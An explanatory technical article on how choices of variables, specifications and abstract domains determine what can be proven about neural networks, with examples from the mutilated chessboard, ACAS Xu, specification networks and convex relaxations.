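# How the choice of representation decides what can be checked about a neural network

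## What makes a property of a neural network checkable?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure has tuned until the function does something useful. Before relying on one, people want to know how it behaves, for instance whether a slight change to a photograph can change the label the network gives it, or whether a collision-avoidance system can steer an aircraft the wrong way. To check such a claim, someone first has to choose the variables used to state it and to describe the network. A representation consists of those variables and the map that links them to the system's raw numbers. The choice of representation can make the check trivial or hopeless, as a puzzle that doesn't involve neural networks shows.

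If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying placements by hand is not a practical way to show this, because there are far too many and each failed attempt rules out very little. But there is a short proof using the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

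McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, put this puzzle to the theorem-proving programs of the day. The impossibility is easy to state in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists" over individual objects, but the counting argument does not carry over readily, and he conjectured that the problem would be very hard for programs. McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, attributed the difficulty to the vocabulary. His plain formulation had predicates for which neighbour shares a domino with a given square, but it could not express the colours, or even how many squares have a given property. In set theory, the colour of a square can be defined in one step as the remainder when its row number plus its column number is divided by two.

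Computers can solve the ordinary board without the idea. McCarthy mentions two programs that did so by searching over 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each square and direction, and one of them took 5.3 seconds on a 1990s PC. Larger boards are much harder. Many SAT solvers, which decide whether any setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a formula, rely on an inference rule called resolution. Dantchev's *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles* proves a tight lower bound on the length of any resolution proof of the puzzle. The bound is exponential in the size of the board, so no search strategy can avoid exponentially long proofs as long as the solver keeps to that rule and those variables. At the 2018 SAT Competition, the boards ran from 15×15 to 20×20, and Heule, Kiesl and Biere's *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* reports that no solver finished the two largest within 5,000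 seconds.

Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, measured what better variables are worth here. For the 20×20 board an ordinary solver produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses, a clause being one "this or that" line of the formula. They added variables that work as counters:

- Squares of one colour get weight 1 and squares of the other get weight 2. Any domino then weighs 3, which is zero if one keeps only remainders on division by 3.
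- Going through the board column by column, the proof adds up the weights of the left halves of the dominoes that stick out into the next column.
- The missing corner forces this sum to be 2 at the first column, and every full column passes it on unchanged.
- The last column, with its own corner missing, needs the sum to be 1, which is a contradiction.

Proofs of this form have fewer than a million clauses for boards up to about 140×140. The colours appear again in these proofs as weights. No one has to take the new variables on trust, because the proof defines each of them from the old ones and a formally verified program can check the result.

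Heule, Kiesl and Biere found short proofs that don't use colour. Two horizontal dominoes, one above the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side, so a proof can forbid the first arrangement without changing whether a tiling exists. With this rule and a similar one, they produced a proof for the 50×50 board in about a second. They also point out that adding the colours to the formula would not help resolution at all, but would make the problem easy for cutting planes, a method that reasons by adding up inequalities. The usefulness of a variable therefore depends on which rules of inference are available.

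*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports a similar result. AI coding agents wrote specialised solvers for 189 families of formulas, including three solvers for the mutilated chessboard, each using a different proof format. The solver that turned the clauses back into counting constraints solved all five held-out instances. The other two solved three and one, and the general-purpose baseline solved two. Five instances is a small test, and the solvers differ in more than their proof format, but the result is what one would expect from the theory.

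Saul Amarel made choosing a representation a research problem of its own in the 1960s. *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* uses the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, with the cannibals never outnumbering the missionaries wherever there are missionaries. If each person is tracked separately, six people and a boat on two banks make 128 situations. If one records only the boat's position and how many of each kind are on each bank, there are 32. Amarel went through five reformulations, and the last needs practically no search however many people have to cross. He advised looking for the coarsest elements that can still express the rules. Counts are enough in this puzzle because the rules depend only on numbers, but they would not be enough if one particular missionary were unable to row.

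### Networks and their properties

In the standard definition, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, also use, a network $N$ is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums, and applies a simple nonlinear function:

$$x_i = \sigma(W_i x_{i-1} + B_i)$$

Here $x_0$ is the input, $W_i$ and $B_i$ are the weights and offsets learned in training, and $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in $x_i$ for a given input are that layer's activations, and each hidden unit that produces one is a neuron. Language models have a more complicated structure and start from tokens (pieces of text turned into vectors), but they also contain layers of this kind.

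A behavioural property then takes the form "for every input $x$ that satisfies Φ, the output $N(x)$ satisfies Ψ". Once someone has written Φ and Ψ precisely enough for a program to check, the pair is a specification. The most studied example is local robustness. Fix an image $x_0$ to which the network gives the label $i_0$. Φ allows every image in which no pixel differs from $x_0$ by more than a small number ε, and Ψ requires the score of label $i_0$ to stay above every other score:

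$$\min_{i \neq i_0}\big(N(x)_{i_0} - N(x)_i\big) > 0$$

An input that satisfies the input condition Φ but violates the output condition Ψ is a counterexample. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small example in which a function adds 1 to its input, Φ is $x \le 0.1$, and Ψ requires an output of at most 1. The input 0.1 produces 1.1, so the property is false. Albarghouthi stresses that properties of this kind concern a network's inputs and outputs and don't specify how the network computes the output.

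**Testing** means running the network on particular inputs from Φ. A single counterexample refutes the property, but passing tests guarantee it only if they cover all of Φ, which is rarely possible. For example, the images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images.

**Proving** means covering all of Φ in one argument. A ReLU network can be checked case by case. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and fixing which of the two happens at every neuron makes the network a linear function, which is easy to check. But $K$ neurons give up to $2^K$ cases, so practical verifiers replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set of simpler shape, and compute the lowest margin by which Ψ could hold anywhere in it. If that margin is positive, the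 property holds, because every real output lies inside the larger set. If it is negative, the apparent violation may lie in the part of the larger set that the network cannot reach. Branch and bound then picks one ReLU, treats its two cases separately, and tries again on each. On five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues recorded search trees of between 163 and 2,535 subproblems, so a decent approximation avoids nearly all of the $2^K$ cases.

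**Interpreting** a network means working out what its activations represent or what algorithm they carry out. It produces statements such as "this neuron is active when the text is in French". Such a statement describes the inside of the network, and a further argument is needed to predict from it what the network will do. People interpret networks anyway, largely because nobody knows how to write Φ and Ψ for much of what they want to know about a language model, such as whether an answer is honest.

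### Sound, complete and faithful

The chessboard also illustrates the three words that describe how far we can rely on a check. Suppose a program is given a board with some squares missing and has to certify that dominoes cannot cover it. The program counts the remaining squares of each colour and certifies the board if the two counts differ.

This check is *sound*, meaning that it never passes a false property. If the numbers of black and white squares differ, no covering exists. The check is not *complete*, meaning able to pass every true property. Suppose we remove from a full board the two white neighbours of a black corner and two black squares other than that corner. The board then has 30 squares of each colour, so the colour count cannot certify that a covering is impossible, even though no domino can cover the corner. Trying every placement would be a complete check, given unlimited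 time.

A representation is *faithful* for a conclusion if it keeps the relation to the system that the conclusion relies on, so it makes no sense to call a representation faithful without saying for which conclusion. The two colour totals are faithful for inferring from "unequal" that no covering exists, but not for inferring from "equal" that a covering exists, because they don't record which squares touch.

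A neural network verifier that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron can be sound, but it is incomplete. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0. The verifier can't prove this, because the two ranges allow any difference from −1 to 1. Branch and bound restores completeness for ReLU networks by splitting the problem into cases until each one can be decided. In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit and may stop without an answer.

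### Where the choice comes in

Checking a neural network involves choosing a representation in three places, one of which is the specification. Albarghouthi discusses a collision-avoidance network whose inputs include the distance to the other aircraft, the two speeds and the angles between them, so a rule about distant, slow intruders can be written directly into the specification Φ. An image classifier's only inputs are pixels. "There is a pedestrian in the picture" is not a condition on any pixel or short list of pixels, and correct recognition of pedestrians has no mathematical definition to check against. Albarghouthi is among those who think specifying is harder than verifying.

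Another is the abstraction inside the proof, a simpler description that stands for many states of the network at once. A verifier may track a separate range for each neuron or use sloped lines that relate one neuron to the next. Each such family of shapes, called an abstract domain, discards different information. The user of the verifier may never see this choice.

The last is the set of units in which people read the internals. They can examine individual neurons, or directions in activation space that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, has learned to identify. The same activations can be described in many such ways, and arithmetic alone does not determine which description matches the concepts the network uses.

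A choice of representation can fail in two ways. The first is that the property cannot be stated in the chosen variables, or can be stated but takes too much computation to check. For example, nobody can write down correct recognition of pedestrians as a condition on pixels. The chessboard puzzle is easy to state in terms of domino placements, but its resolution proofs grow exponentially as the board gets larger. This kind of failure is inconvenient but easy to notice, because the verifier runs out of time or nobody manages to write Ψ, so it doesn't lead anyone to believe something false.

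A check can also succeed on a description that doesn't match the system. Albarghouthi's specification for a change in brightness allows each pixel to move by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a valid proof of that property doesn't cover a change of 0.2. The network in the proof can also differ from the one in use. The usual definition treats weights and activations as real numbers, while a chip rounds them at every step, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold on the hardware unless it also bounds the rounding error. The danger is greater with interpretation, because a label such as "French text" can fit every example anyone has looked at and still be wrong about the next one. A sound verifier with a badly chosen abstraction only fails to certify a true property, but there is no similar safeguard against choosing the wrong specification or the wrong units, because the result looks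 the same as a success.

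## Which properties can be stated over pixels or tokens, and what is done about the rest?

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard example of a system whose safety rules engineers can write directly in a network's input variables. It advises an aircraft how to turn when another comes near. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The table can be replaced by 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a complete verifier to check ten rules on these networks.

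Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the intruder, the angle ψ between the two headings, and the two speeds in feet per second. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is in use. That network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the lowest score wins. One rule forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

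$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

The verifier proved this rule for all 42 networks the team tested. Anyone who knows aviation can read the condition and question whether it is the right one. The aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second, so the rule covers only the last second before they meet. Someone who finds that too narrow can raise the 1,800-foot limit.

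Readable variables also help when a rule fails. Under one rule, if the intruder is at a very different altitude and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input on which the network did neither and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this fault, and retraining was meant to fix it. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the rule.

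Each of the ten rules concerns a single piece of advice. None of them implies that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on a sequence of decisions and on how both aircraft move. In *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 safety-related properties that researchers have verified on these networks, now a common benchmark, but they still ask whether anyone can verify the safety of such a system even in principle.

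### Balls of pixels

The usual specification for an image classifier is local robustness, which requires every image within a small distance ε of a labelled image to get the same label. A person supplied that label, so nobody has to define what the digit 7, for example, looks like.

The balls around training images are too small to contain new images. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) show this in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* with a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even the closest training image differs from it by 0.53 at some pixel. Yet changing that training image's pixels by no more than 0.2 can make the network read it as an 8. A ball big enough to contain the test image would therefore also contain the misread one, and the robustness claim would be false. In every digit class, the two most similar images are much further apart than 0.05,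 the largest radius (ε) used for MNIST in the 2021 edition of the field's annual competition. By their count, proofs for the balls around all the training images would cover none of the test images.

### The embedding gap

Many of the rules that people care about are hard to express in pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example that a self-driving car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. The input condition would have to cover every position, shape and orientation a stop sign can have in a picture. A computer can evaluate a condition on pixels for any picture, so a condition that held for exactly the pictures with stop signs would be a perfect stop-sign detector. If people could write that condition by hand, they would not need machine learning to detect stop signs.

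Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, describe the problem in general terms. Rules refer to things people can interpret, such as metres or road signs. An embedding function $e$ turns these into the vector of numbers that the network receives, and an unembedding function $u$ turns the network's output back into something meaningful. A safety proof for the complete system then has three parts:

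- Any controller with property A keeps the system safe.
- Any network $g$ with property B gives a controller $u \circ g \circ e$ with property A.
- The trained network has property B.

People can prove the first part in an interactive theorem prover, where they build the proof and a computer checks it. Network verifiers handle the last part. Neither tool is suited to the middle part, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for it the *embedding gap*. More loosely, it is the gap between the objects a rule is about and the numbers a network receives.

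Their own example is a case in which algebra closes the gap. A car has to stay on a straight road in a changing cross-wind, using a slightly inaccurate position sensor. Let $c$ and $p$ be the current and previous readings in metres from the centre of the road, and $y$ the change in velocity that the controller recommends. The car stays on the road if, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

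$$|y + 2c - p| < 1.25$$

The network receives the readings after rescaling from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so $c = 8x_0 - 4$ and $p = 8x_1 - 4$. Substituting these gives

$$y + 2c - p = 16x_0 - 8x_1 + y - 4$$

A violation is therefore an input with $x_0$ and $x_1$ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which $16x_0 - 8x_1 + y$ is at most 2.75 or at least 5.25. The team's tool automatically derives these two queries from a rule that a road engineer can read, even though the number 2.75 would mean nothing to that engineer.

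This works because the embedding is a formula. When a camera supplies the input, the embedding consists of light, a lens and a sensor, and no formula turns "there is a stop sign ahead" into inequalities on pixels. (Some researchers put an image generator in the camera's place, which does give them a formula.)

Some properties of text models can also be stated over tokens. For example, a rule can forbid a language model from outputting a particular string, or require that a classifier's label not change when certain words are replaced by synonyms from a fixed list. But a rule against revealing someone's address in any wording can't be stated this way, because nobody could list every wording. Even the synonym rule depends on which synonyms someone chose to list, and Geng and colleagues mention sentences that differ by one synonym as a case where it is unclear what should count as "similar".

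### A second network inside the specification

Xie and colleagues propose to let a network define the condition that nobody can write. Suppose $f$ is the network that drives the car. One trains another network, $g$, only to recognise stop signs, and then states the rule as

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

The network $g$ is called a specification network. Since both networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, a verifier can write both as constraints on the same picture $x$ and search for a picture that violates the rule. This required only modest changes to an existing verifier, Marabou.

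They tried the method on 2,200 small tasks with handwritten digits and German traffic signs. To keep the computation manageable, they shrank the traffic signs to 16×16 pixels and gave the networks a few dozen hidden neurons. One property was that $f$ assigns a picture to a given class whenever $g$ recognises that class. On traffic signs, the verifier proved this for every network. On digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Two other kinds of property, about confidence and whether two networks compute nearly the same function, failed in every case. They had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, and they suspect the low resolution explains the successes on traffic signs.

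Counterexamples to a rule about all possible pictures are often random noise, which does not help in fixing the network. Xie and colleagues therefore used another kind of specification network, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and usually reproduces unfamiliar pictures poorly. If the rule applies only to pictures that the autoencoder reproduces with little error, the counterexamples look much more like digits.

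The rule uses one unverified network, $g$, to check another, $f$. A proof that the rule holds for every picture would show that $g$ misses every stop sign for which $f$ fails to brake. The car's failure rate on stop signs therefore can't exceed the detector's miss rate on the same signs, which engineers can estimate by testing. So the proof replaces a question about a complicated driving network with a question about a specialised detector, which might also serve for checking other driving networks. The detector still has to be tested, because one that never answered "yes" would make the rule true of every driving network.

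Xie and colleagues answer the objection by recommending that the two networks be as independent as possible. They consider it crucial to train the specification network on different data, preferably with a different architecture and training settings, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks, which would make someone other than the manufacturer responsible for the definition. But separately trained networks can still fail on the same pictures, for example if neither dataset contains stop signs covered in snow.

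### A detector that reads the network's own activations

Verifying two networks starting from the pixels is slow, and real driving networks are far larger than the ones in those tests. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, studies a network from Audi that takes an image of the road and computes the next point the car should head for. The team attached a small detector, which they call an input property characteriser, to the activations of a layer near the output. People label images by whether, for example, the road bends to the right, and the detector learns to tell the two groups apart.

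The verifier can now leave out the camera image and all the early layers. It searches for values at the chosen layer that make the detector report a right-hand bend while the remaining layers steer to the far left. If the search covers every set of values that the layer can produce and finds no such case, the network never steers to the far left when the detector reports a right-hand bend.

In practice, the provable range of the layer's values is too wide for the verification to succeed. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training data, and in some cases the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. They verified the property within these limits. A monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever the activations leave the limits, because the proof no longer applies.

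Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, researchers proved that a driving network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. For another condition, whether there are vehicles in adjacent lanes, some detectors did little better than chance, probably because layers near the output discard information the network does not need for its answer. A property stated over late activations can refer only to differences that those activations still preserve.

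The guarantee assumes that the detector is right about every picture, including new ones. Cheng and colleagues call this assumption "perfect generalization", and they offer a statistical guarantee for when it fails. Let γ be the probability that a picture shows a right-hand bend but the detector does not report one. The proof does not cover such pictures, so the claim holds with probability 1 − γ. The statistical guarantee also requires that the network behave safely on any training pictures the detector gets wrong.

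The size of γ in bad conditions matters a great deal because the detector is less independent than a specification network: its only input is the driving network's activations. If glare makes the early layers fail to encode a bend in the road, the driving network may steer the wrong way, and the detector, which reads the same activations, will probably miss the bend too. The proof does not cover this case. The monitor may not help either, since the activations may look like those for an ordinary straight road.

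The whole rule can also be stated in terms of concepts, with detectors on both sides. For example, whenever the detectors for wheels and a windscreen respond, the network should rank "car" above "bird". Such a rule is easy to read, but it relies on a separate claim about each detector. Concept-bottleneck networks, which compute their answers from labelled concepts, have these variables built in.

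### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues write specifications over the network's own neurons, so they need neither a second network nor human descriptions of the input. They observed that pictures of the same digit tend to switch the same neurons on and off, even when their pixels differ a lot. For each digit, they recorded which neurons were active for at least a fraction δ of its training images and which were inactive for at least that fraction. These neurons and their states form the digit's activation pattern, and the other neurons can be in either state. For the digit 1, for example, the specification is that the network labels every input that matches the pattern as a 1.

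The choice of δ decides how useful the pattern is. The counts for the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 are as follows:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 1, the pattern includes only neurons that behave identically on every training image of the digit 1. Nearly every image of a 1 satisfies it, but it is too loose to prove much. Even within a ball of 0.2 around one image, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels. At δ = 0.99, the pattern includes more neurons, and the verifier proved that no input that follows it can get a wrong label. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, compared with none for pixel balls around training images. The 84% applies only to this digit, though it is sometimes quoted for MNIST as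 a whole. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their patterns at the same setting. On a harder set of colour photographs, combining patterns with pixel balls ten times the usual size allowed proofs for three of seven pictures, each against a single wrong label.

The team also proved that at δ = 0.99 no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. This check is useful because at δ = 1 they could construct such inputs for every pair of digits.

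Both sides of the rule now describe the same network, so the proof shows only that a certain internal state always leads to the answer "1". The evidence that this state occurs only when the picture contains a 1 comes from testing (the column of zeros in the table). Geng and colleagues regard the pattern as, to some extent, a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. That seems fair, because MNIST's test images closely resemble its training images. But if a network had learned to recognise trucks by the motorway behind them, its pattern for "truck" would contain the same mistake, and the proof could still succeed.

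Software can check with little computation whether a new picture follows the pattern. If it does, the proof certifies that the network's answer is consistent with the pattern. Otherwise, as with the remaining 16% of the 1s, the network still gives an answer, but without a certificate.

### From a sentence to a query

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, start from rules in ordinary English, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." No fixed set of pixels corresponds to "beak", but in any one photograph the beak occupies particular pixels. Their program works on one photograph at a time:

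- A language model extracts the object ("beak") and the change ("occlude") from the sentence.
- An object detector that accepts free-text descriptions draws a box around the beak.
- The user looks at the box and approves or rejects it.
- The program writes a standard robustness query in which only the pixels inside the box may change, and passes it to an unmodified verifier.

The team checked the steps by hand on photographs of birds from 200 species. The language models identified the right object in 85% to 98% of cases and the right change in 95% to 98%. The detector found the object in the photograph much less often, in 55% of cases with its best single setting and 23% with its worst. At least one setting was right in 83% of cases, but a user would have to know which one. On a table of credit applications, where "age" is one of the columns, the right input was located every time. The inputs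 to ACAS Xu are also named quantities, so they are just as easy to locate.

In this approach, the unverified networks help write the specification by producing a box that a person can see, but they take no part in the proof. Elboher and colleagues rely on the user to approve the box, and the program returns "unknown" if the user rejects it. For a single photograph, this is a better safeguard than a detector hidden inside the property. It does not scale to a rule about all photographs, because someone would have to look at every box. Even with an approved box, a verifier may prove that no change within it alters the label, but a real leaf in front of the beak could also cast a shadow outside the box, which the proof would not cover.

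Translating a rule into a query can introduce small errors even when the variables have names. For example, Elboher and colleagues give the rule that a credit decision should not change for applicants "younger than 50", and translate the age condition as "at most 50". This error is harmless because the query covers slightly more than the rule requires. An error in the other direction would leave out some applicants, and the verifier could not detect it.

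### Ordinary software

In ordinary software, many of the variables needed to state a useful property already have meanings. For example, a program has a buffer of known length and a position at which it reads. Reading past the end is an error under the rules of the machine or the programming language, so nobody has to train a detector for it.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test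 Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the proofs cover only 239 test programs that call the libraries, so they don't establish that the libraries are secure in general. Each test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input below 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Proofs now take less work, which is encouraging for neural networks. Formal verification of software used to take years of expert work, and help like Claude's could make it easier to prove properties of networks once someone has stated them. The libraries also show a safer way to use an unverified network. Claude proposed the proofs, and a program can check each step, so a mistake by Claude leads to a rejected proof. A proof checker can't catch a mistake by a specification network, because that mistake changes what the proven claim means.

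The project does not make the stop-sign rule easier to write. "Exits normally" is convenient because it can be stated without specifying what the program is for. An image library can exit normally and still return the wrong picture. Similarly, a proof that the software running a driving network never crashes would not show that the network obeys stop signs.

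## How does the shape of an abstraction decide whether a proof succeeds?

Each rule for ACAS Xu is easy to write down but covers infinitely many inputs. To check all of these inputs at once, a verifier replaces the set of values that a layer can produce with a simpler set that contains it. The shapes available for these simpler sets can determine whether the verifier is able to prove a true property.

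The general theory of such replacements is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 as a way to analyse ordinary programs. An abstract domain is a set of descriptions, such as "x lies between −1 and 1". A *concretisation map* γ turns a description $a$ into the set $\gamma(a)$ of all values that fit it. An *abstraction map* α turns a set of values into the tightest description that covers it. For example, α turns {−1, 0.3, 1} into the interval from −1 to 1, and γ turns that interval into the set of every number from −1 to 1, not just the original three.

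Every step $f$ of the program then needs a counterpart $f^\#$ that works on descriptions. In a neural network, the steps are weighted sums and ReLUs. The counterpart is sound if, for every description $a$,

$$\{f(x) : x \in \gamma(a)\} \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a))$$

A step is sound if its output description covers everything that $f$ can produce from values that fit its input description. Sound steps can be chained, because the description passed to each layer covers everything the previous layer can output. Albarghouthi finds the same structure in Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small factorial program is correct, which proves a lemma for each instruction and then joins the lemmas. To prove a property of a network, one starts with a description of the input condition Φ, applies the abstract steps in order, and checks that everything that fits the final description satisfies the output condition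 Ψ.

Soundness is a weak requirement, since a step that always returned "any number at all" would be sound but would never prove anything interesting. The formula also doesn't mention α, so it can be used in domains where some sets have no tightest description. For example, there is no smallest polygon around a disc, because one can always cut off another corner.

### One property in three domains

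Let $x$ be a number between −1 and 1, and take two neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Their sum is the absolute value of $x$, so $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$ for every such $x$.

**Boxes** store the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The proof fails because boxes don't record how two neurons vary together, so they can't rule out a sum of 2, even though that would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

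**Zonotopes** write each value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Here $x = \varepsilon$. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact, but a ReLU has a kink, so the analysis has to enclose it. Between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU lies between the lines $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$. This gives

$$h_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\eta_1, \qquad h_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\eta_2$$

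where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are new noise symbols for the width of the enclosure. In the sum, the two terms with ε cancel:

$$h_1 + h_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\eta_1 + \tfrac14\eta_2$$

This lies between 0 and 1, so the proof succeeds. It works because both expressions contain the same symbol ε, which records that both neurons depend on $x$.

A zonotope can also give a looser range than a box. For $h_1$ alone, the expression above allows values from −1/2 to 1, but the box gives the correct range from 0 to 1. A verifier that used only this zonotope could not prove that $h_1$, the output of a ReLU, is never negative. Verifiers can compute both and keep the tighter bound.

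**Polyhedra** are sets defined by any number of linear inequalities. The tightest linear inequalities for a single ReLU on this range are $h_1 \ge 0$, $h_1 \ge x$ and $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$, which form a triangle around its graph. The corresponding triangle for $h_2$ gives $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Adding the two upper bounds gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$, and the polyhedron also includes the constraints $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$.

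### What precision costs

A box needs two numbers per neuron, and computing it takes only a few times as much work as running the network once. It fits loosely around tilted shapes, and the resulting error can grow quickly when an analysis applies a rotation many times.

In a zonotope, every neuron can have a coefficient for every noise symbol, and each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds another symbol. For an image with 784 pixels and 1,000 such ReLUs, a neuron in the last layer may therefore need 1,784 coefficients.

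General polyhedra can express any relation that a zonotope can, but they usually require too much computation. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, and some standard operations on polyhedra have to list corners or produce very large numbers of inequalities. Practical verifiers therefore use restricted polyhedra, such as those with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron.

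A tool can also describe a set as the union of several boxes or zonotopes. This is the only option here that can describe a set with a gap or a dent. The number of pieces can double at every uncertain ReLU, so tools limit it.

The domain alone doesn't settle the result, because the same domain allows different sound steps for a ReLU. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 that should always prefer class B to class A. Its hidden neurons are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_2 + 1)$ and $h_2 = 3x_2 + 1$, and B's lead over A is

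$$4.2 - 2h_1 - 0.1h_2$$

The smallest true lead is 0.1, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Boxes combine the worst values $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 4$ and get a lead of −0.2, although $h_1$ can be 2 only when $h_2$ is 1.

The zonotope analysis of Anderson and colleagues cuts the zonotope where the ReLU's argument changes sign, treats each piece separately, and then encloses both results in a single zonotope. That zonotope contains the impossible point $h_1 = h_2 = 2$, where the lead is zero, so this proof also fails. The proof succeeds if the analysis keeps the two pieces separate. It also succeeds without any cutting if the analysis uses the sloped enclosure from the worked example, which gives $h_1 \le (x_1 - 3x_2 + 1)/2 + 1$. The lead is then at least $1.1 - x_1 + 2.7x_2$, which is never below 0.1.

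It is hard to predict which abstraction will work, so Anderson and colleagues built a tool, Charon, that learns to choose one. For each query, Charon first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, a policy tuned on earlier problems picks an abstract domain, and Charon attempts a proof. If the proof fails, the policy picks where to split the input region in two, and Charon starts again on each part. A bad policy would slow Charon down but could not lead it to a false proof, since every domain the policy can pick is sound. Charon solved 2.6 times as many benchmarks as the verifier ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

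### What no convex shape can prove

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Single boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra are convex. A *convex relaxation* is any method that encloses the behaviour of neurons or layers in convex sets. For some true properties, no method in a certain class of convex relaxations can find a proof.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate this with a network whose two inputs range from −1 to 1. Its first layer computes

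$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5)$$

and the remaining layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$ out of further ReLUs. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both positive, their sum is at most 1. Otherwise at least one of them is zero. The reachable points thus form a small triangle at the origin with two spikes, which run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). On this set the output is never less than 1.

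Any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The network can't reach this point, and the output there would be 0. A relaxation that treats one layer at a time still has to pass (1, 1) on to the next layer, so its lower bound is at most 0 however many inequalities it uses, and it can't even prove that the output stays above 0.5.

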